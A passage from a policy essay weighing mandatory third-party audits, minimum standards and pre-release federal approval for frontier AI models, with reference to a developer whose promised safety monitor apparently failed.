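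Americans for Responsible Innovation, like some other groups, wants verification and minimum standards as well as disclosure, and it also wants federal experts to have emergency powers. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's Code, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". Governor Newsom's experts and the Illinois legislature also support outside checks.

Mandatory audits have been hard to pass into law. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped a similar one after fierce opposition. Opponents can argue that there are too few qualified auditors and no agreed method, so a company might get a certificate that means little. Supporters can answer that the law would cover only a handful of developers and that auditors can already check simple facts, such as whether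 a promised monitor was running, which would have been enough in Tarn's case. Minimum standards are harder to keep current. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests starting with the best practices that companies have already adopted, so that the agency would at least have standards shown to be workable.

Federal approval before release has had fewer steady supporters. OpenAI supported it in 2023 but later opposed it, and the current bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal does not require it. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a process that would release models only "after they've been proven safe". The June order made the process voluntary.

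Shavell's model provides the strongest argument for approval, since neither damages nor fines can make up for a harm too large for any company to pay for. Approval is also the only government tool that reliably comes before a developer publishes weights. The best objection is that nobody can yet prove a frontier model safe, so officials would either block nearly everything or approve models on weak evidence. They could also favour companies that support the president.

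Defenders of an approval requirement could propose limiting it to models that reach the highest capability thresholds, publishing the tests, setting a deadline for decisions and allowing an appeal. Officials would still make mistakes, but for those few models a delay of some weeks does much less harm than the disaster it might prevent. For an ordinary model with a faulty monitor, such as Tarn's, a certificate and a quick restriction would provide most of the same protection with less burden.
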